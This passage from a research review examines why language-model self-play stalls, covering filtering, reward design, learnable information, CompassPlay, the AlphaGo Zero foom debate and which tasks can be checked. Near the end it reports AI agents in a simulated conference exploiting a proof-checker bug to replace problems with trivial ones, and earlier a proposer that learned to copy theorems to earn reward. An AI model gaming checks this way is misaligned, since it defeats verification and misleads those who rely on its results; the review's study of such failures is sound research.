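In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering the tasks or rewarding the right answers matters more. As in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, the solver predicts the output of a Python program, and a filter admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always output a single whole number.

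The solver's reward was based either on whether its answer matched the true output or on the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. In the second case, if ten attempts give 5 and six give 8, each 5 gets a reward of 0.625 and each 8 gets 0.375, even if 8 is right. The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

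| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true output | true output | on | 71% | 61% |
| true output | agreement | on | 67% | 63% |
| claimed output | agreement | on | 67% | 60% |
| true output | true output | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| claimed output | true output | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| claimed output | agreement | off | 0.7% | 18% |

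In Python, the outcome depended on the filter, whichever reward was used. Without it, the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run, so even a reward based on the true output became uninformative. Such programs are impossible in the tiny language, where solvers rewarded for true answers stayed close to their starting accuracy without a filter. A separate filter is therefore unnecessary for stability when the environment already rules out ambiguous tasks.

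When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the collapse came faster with a proposer that used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner tasks, which let the solver settle on a shared wrong answer more quickly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

When 5% of the failed programs were deliberately let through the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on new tasks of the same type was still 65% when 20% of the failed programs were let through, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. A broader average of several tests didn't reveal this drop, because it stayed near its starting level even at 40%.

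Training with the strict filter was stable, but learning still slowed after about 160 steps and stagnated after about 440, by which time fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training set. These experiments trained one 4-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps. Longer runs might also show the eventual decline that He and colleagues found with rewards based on agreement.

The Lean results show that a validity filter solves only part of the problem. Lean checked every proof, but the unguided conjecturer still filled the training set with useless problems.

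### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose a more general explanation. They argue that self-play stalls when new rounds of data stop adding structure that the model can learn. Their measure, which they adopt from earlier work, applies to a learner with limited size C and limited computing time T. Among all the models P within those limits, it picks the one that minimises

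|P| + E[log(1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data X using the model's predictions. For the best model, |P| is the learnable information, and the second term is the information that still looks random to the learner.

A million zeros contain almost no learnable information because a tiny model predicts them perfectly. The same is true of a million coin tosses, because no model can predict them and a larger one would only add bits. A collection of programs and their outputs can contain more, because a larger model that captures how the programs work can save more bits than are needed to describe it, provided that it fits within the learner's limits.

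Wei Liu and colleagues cite a mathematical result about functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For n-bit inputs, a learner with limited computing time has at least c log n more bits of uncertainty when it predicts the input from the output than when it predicts the output from the input, for some constant c. This shows that a proposer can create hard problems with little computation, but not that a language model will find useful ones or that solving them will lead to lasting improvement.

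Wei Liu and colleagues argue for updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity over time, and having it actively look for outside information. In their small experiments with Absolute Zero's task types, stronger proposers produced data with more learnable information. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the solver got worse. This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether deliberately raising the amount would make improvement last longer. They also caution that the measure of learnable information is new and that some learnable structure may be irrelevant to the task.

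### Rewarding problems for their effect on the solver

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure more directly whether a problem is worth practising. It compares two gradients, which show how changes to the solver's weights would affect its error. One gradient, g, comes from a proposed problem with a checked solution, and the other, r, comes from reference problems that represent the desired ability. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

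g · r / (‖g‖ ‖r‖).

In a network with only two weights, a problem with gradient (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference gradient of (4, 3), while one with gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.28. Even if both problems have the same solve rate, a small training step on the first should help more with the reference problems.

CompassPlay trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Absolute Zero's programming tasks, with a reference set of 32 human-written mathematics problems that the proposer never saw.

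| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| before any training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| none (only the solver's reward) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's difficulty reward did no better in mathematics than giving the proposer no reward, although the version without a reward was run only once. CompassPlay's gain in mathematics is promising but uncertain, because its average had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs.

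The developers also tested the method on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 Lean problems. The proposer was given a solved theorem, whose proof also served as the reference, and it learned to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Copying stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards when the developers multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original.

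With this correction, CompassPlay solved 2,031 problems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty. CompassPlay needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach 2,010. The saving looks large partly because both methods were improving slowly by then, so solving even a few more problems took many GPU-hours. Each method had only one run.

### Outside information and closed loops

These remedies differ in how much they bring in from outside the model:

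| Method | Outside information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | none after the original model | below its starting score by round ten |
| R-Diverse | separate models that write and compare programs | still rising after five rounds |
| R-Quest | validity labels from a stronger model | stable for ten rounds, with little gain after the fifth |
| Pu and colleagues' filtered self-play | a program interpreter | stagnated after about 440 steps |
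| Self-Guided Self-Play | target problems, Lean and a scoring guide written by people | fitted limit of 67.1% |
| CompassPlay in Lean | target problems and Lean | 61% of the problems solved after 150 rounds |

Documents are another source of information, and they improved SPICE's scores. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended tasks. A proposer writes tasks based on documents, a solver searches for the information it needs, and a language model grades the answers against a list of criteria. *SCOPE* calls this "data-free" because it needs no prepared questions or answers, but the documents can still supply facts the model doesn't know.

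None of these experiments found a purely closed loop that kept improving. R-Zero, the closest to one, collapsed. R-Quest needs no stronger model once self-play begins, but it still relies on that model's labels, which it keeps mixing into training. Outside information has delayed the plateau without removing it. An interpreter or proof checker can keep the answers correct, but the proposer still has to find new problems worth solving.

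## Whether self-play can raise capability without limit

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player, starting with little more than the rules of the game. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about how far this success extends beyond games. So far, language models that set their own problems have eventually stopped improving.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an outcome they called "foom". In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to argue that sudden gains were unlikely because an AI system would need knowledge people had built up over a long time and specialised components from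 many companies.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using the knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it became stronger than earlier versions. DeepMind built it from a single network and a search, without a market of suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far above human level, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but AlphaGo Zero mastered in three days the same closed system that people had taken centuries to learn.

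Hanson replied that simple tools have long been superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He asked whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Most practical problems require complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more good tool was little evidence either way. He thought systems that are both strong and broad would be better evidence. The human brain is arguably one such system, and he expected future AI systems to provide more examples.

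### How the two positions have fared

Such AI systems now exist, and in one respect they support Yudkowsky's view. Language models can write, program and prove theorems using one general type of network, the transformer. Yudkowsky later wrote that his position had been too moderate, because general systems needed so little architectural complexity. He added that more computation alone might take them past human level, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary.

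Other developments look more like what Hanson described. Language models learned from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero had done without. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, attributes gains in training efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes a $10 billion industry that has emerged to make training tasks for AI laboratories. To teach a model to handle a cross-border company buyout, for example, a supplier hires an expert in such deals to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy thousands of these environments.

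The speed of progress is still disputed. According to invertedpassion, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Patel (2026) cites this finding in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* to argue that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. Earlier that year, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. He also observed that two or three laboratories were pulling ahead of the others. The field is therefore more concentrated than the ecology of companies Hanson expected, but no single system has outgrown the world economy.

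### The case that arms races run dry

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that competition alone cannot keep producing new abilities. Joel Leibo, a co-author, had helped introduce the idea of an autocurriculum five years earlier.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues start from the limits of fixed data. A model that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. Learners therefore need to produce new data, which reinforcement learning lets them do by acting. But in a small, unchanging world, a learner soon settles on the same actions in the same situations, and its experience stops changing. The researchers want "compounding innovation", in which using one discovery creates the conditions for the next.

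An arms race can do this for a while. But as players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue, the strategies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in circles, and the players' experience stops being new. They look to biology for other sources of novelty, each of which also has limits:

| Mechanism | How it creates new experience | Why it may stop |
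|---|---|---|
| Population pressure | crowding rewards those who find unused resources | individuals may never reach outcomes that require cooperation |
| Social relationships | individuals who know one another can cooperate, cheat and detect cheating | the group can settle into a new equilibrium |
| Social learning | useful skills spread by imitation | copying can crowd out invention |
| Major evolutionary transitions | units join into a larger one and specialise, as cells did in animals | the units tend to become simpler |
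| Cumulative culture | language lets each generation build on the last | AI models trained naively on their own output can lose its variety |

Imitation can undermine itself when copying is easier than inventing. Suppose a new technique is worth 10 units to anyone who uses it, and inventing one takes 6 units of effort while copying one takes 1. A copier gains 9 and an inventor only 4, so everyone prefers to copy, and soon no new techniques appear.

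Researchers have tried several of these mechanisms in AI. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, for example, groups of agents grow or shrink according to their rewards, and the resulting crowding pushes agents away from poor strategies that would otherwise be stable. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that each mechanism has had only partial success. They expect a system that combines them to do better, but they have not shown this. In a later essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) likewise suggest that general AI may come from societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

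The argument against arms races is weaker than it first appears, because its main evidence, the spinning-top study, found exceptions such as Colonel Blotto. A limit can also be too distant to matter in practice. KataGo was still getting stronger in 2026 after six years of further training. Moving away from zero-sum games does not by itself sustain progress, since language-model self-play between a proposer and a solver is not zero-sum and has also stalled.

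### Learning from experience instead of human data

David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about what a learner can achieve by itself. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI will have to learn mainly from its own interaction with the world, because imitating people limits how capable it can become. Their idea is broader than self-play, since the experience need not come from an opponent or from problems the learner has set.

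Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to create "superlearners". The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In September it confirmed hiring six people it calls cofounders. Three had worked on AlphaStar, including Wojciech Czarnecki, lead author on the spinning-top study.

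The company still had no product in June, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Its funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver's record with games. To show that the method works elsewhere, the company would need to publish results on tasks without the fixed rules of a game.

### Self-generated data in DeepMind's 2026 report

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes beyond human-level AI: more computation and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that helps improve AI. Self-generated data matters most to the first and last routes.

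Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Training each model on the previous one's raw output is a poor substitute, because performance levels off or even declines. A better method is to spend extra computation improving a model's answers, then train the next model on the improved versions, much as AlphaZero learns from its own searches. They conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. AdA is one of their examples of successful self-generated data, although its progress eventually levelled off.

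Self-play training updates AlphaZero's network weights but leaves its learning algorithm unchanged. Getting better at Go does not enable AlphaZero to design a faster chip or a better learning algorithm, so its progress does not speed up its own training. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this kind of improvement, which works through data, from improvement in a system's code and hardware.

Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, is estimated to grow about tenfold a year. In Hex, tenfold more training compute added about 500 Elo points. A Hex program that received all of that growth would therefore gain a steady 500 points or so a year until it played perfectly, even though its resources were growing exponentially.

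If AI also speeds up AI research, growth itself can accelerate. Let x be the level of capability and k a constant. If x grows at the rate kx, growth is exponential. If it grows at the rate kx², growth is hyperbolic, and

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t),

which becomes infinite at time 1/(kx₀). The table starts from x₀ = 1, with each kind of growth adding 0.1 per year at first:

| Years | Steady growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
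|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite |

The three curves look similar for the first few years, so it is hard to tell them apart using early data. No real quantity grows to infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and delays to flatten such a curve well before that point, but they do not know when this would happen for AI research.

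### Fixed problems and the mathematics of 2026

AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, although the problems were fixed. This seems to count against the assumption behind self-play that fixed tasks eventually stop teaching a learner anything. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also cite an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers.

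These results do not contradict the assumption, because a system can solve a problem without having trained on it. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 1,000. Learning needs a regular mixture of success and failure, but a group of eight attempts would contain a proof less than 1% of the time, so the model would learn almost nothing from training on that theorem. Solving an open problem takes only one success. If the model made 5,000 independent attempts, it would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof, which a proof checker could identify. Real attempts on hard problems also build on one another.

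It is unknown how much self-play in the models' earlier training contributed to the proofs of 2026. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as the initial training on text, or more. These stages often consist of carefully selected data and synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning. The synthetic tasks could be problems that a model set for itself, but people or a separate program could also have generated them. Laboratories also buy environments designed by experts, which are not self-play.

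If human-made tasks produced most of the gains, training on fixed tasks may stall much later than small experiments suggest. A large collection covers many levels of difficulty, so harder problems come within reach as a model masters the easy ones. Laboratories can also commission harder tasks when the old ones stop helping, so the curriculum adapts even though each task is fixed. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiment, adding a guided proposer raised the solver's estimated limit by only 7% over training on a fixed set of problems.

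### Which real tasks can be checked like a game

A Go program can determine the winner of any number of games with certainty and at almost no cost. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. At $100 per game, judging them would have cost $490 million. If each result had taken a day to arrive, training would have lasted more than 13 years, even with 1,000 games running at once.

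Some useful work comes close to these conditions, but much of it does not:

| Task | What checks the result | Speed and cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | the rules | almost free | exact |
| Formal mathematics | a proof checker | fast and cheap | exact about validity, silent about importance |
| Finding security flaws | running the attack | usually fast | clear when an attack works, less so when none does |
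| Writing software | tests | usually fast | covers only what the tests examine |
| Planning a company buyout | an expert's criteria | expensive to design | depends on the expert |
| Developing a drug | experiments and trials | slow and expensive | uncertain, because patients vary |

The tasks near the top are not trivial. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly 1,000 flaws in Linux that let users gain privileges they should not have. They also mention faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which a program can test by comparing outputs. Self-play seems most promising in areas like these, where a learner can both create endless new tasks and check its answers.

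Even an exact checker can fail if the software around it has a flaw. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, described by Genewein and colleagues, AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. A learner trained for millions of rounds has many chances to find such a bug, much as the hide-and-seek agents found errors in their simulator.

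When no program can check an answer, a model's judgement of its own work is a weak substitute for such a check. In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised translations between seven pairs of languages. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less and less consistently. Training on such revisions could make a model's writing smoother without making it more accurate.

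A verifier also has to measure the right thing. In Go it does, because winning is the whole aim. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct but not that it matters, and mathematicians had already singled out the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what deserves evaluation as a separate problem from evaluating it. They also argue that improvement against a fixed external standard tends to converge. To keep improving indefinitely, a system would have to revise the standard too, which would leave it without a fixed measure of its progress.

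AI research is the most disputed case. Patel expects rapid progress in AI research because AI has progressed in fields with checkable answers. Much of the work resembles programming, and a small experiment can give a quick numerical result. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that people were still needed to decide which research problems mattered.

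Self-play faces a stricter limit in sciences that depend on physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that AI trained mainly on human writing cannot form fundamentally new concepts. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. AlphaGo Zero got past human ideas about Go by playing millions of games, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go exactly. New ideas in chemistry or biology have to be tested in real experiments, and a chemical reaction takes just as long however fast the AI learns.
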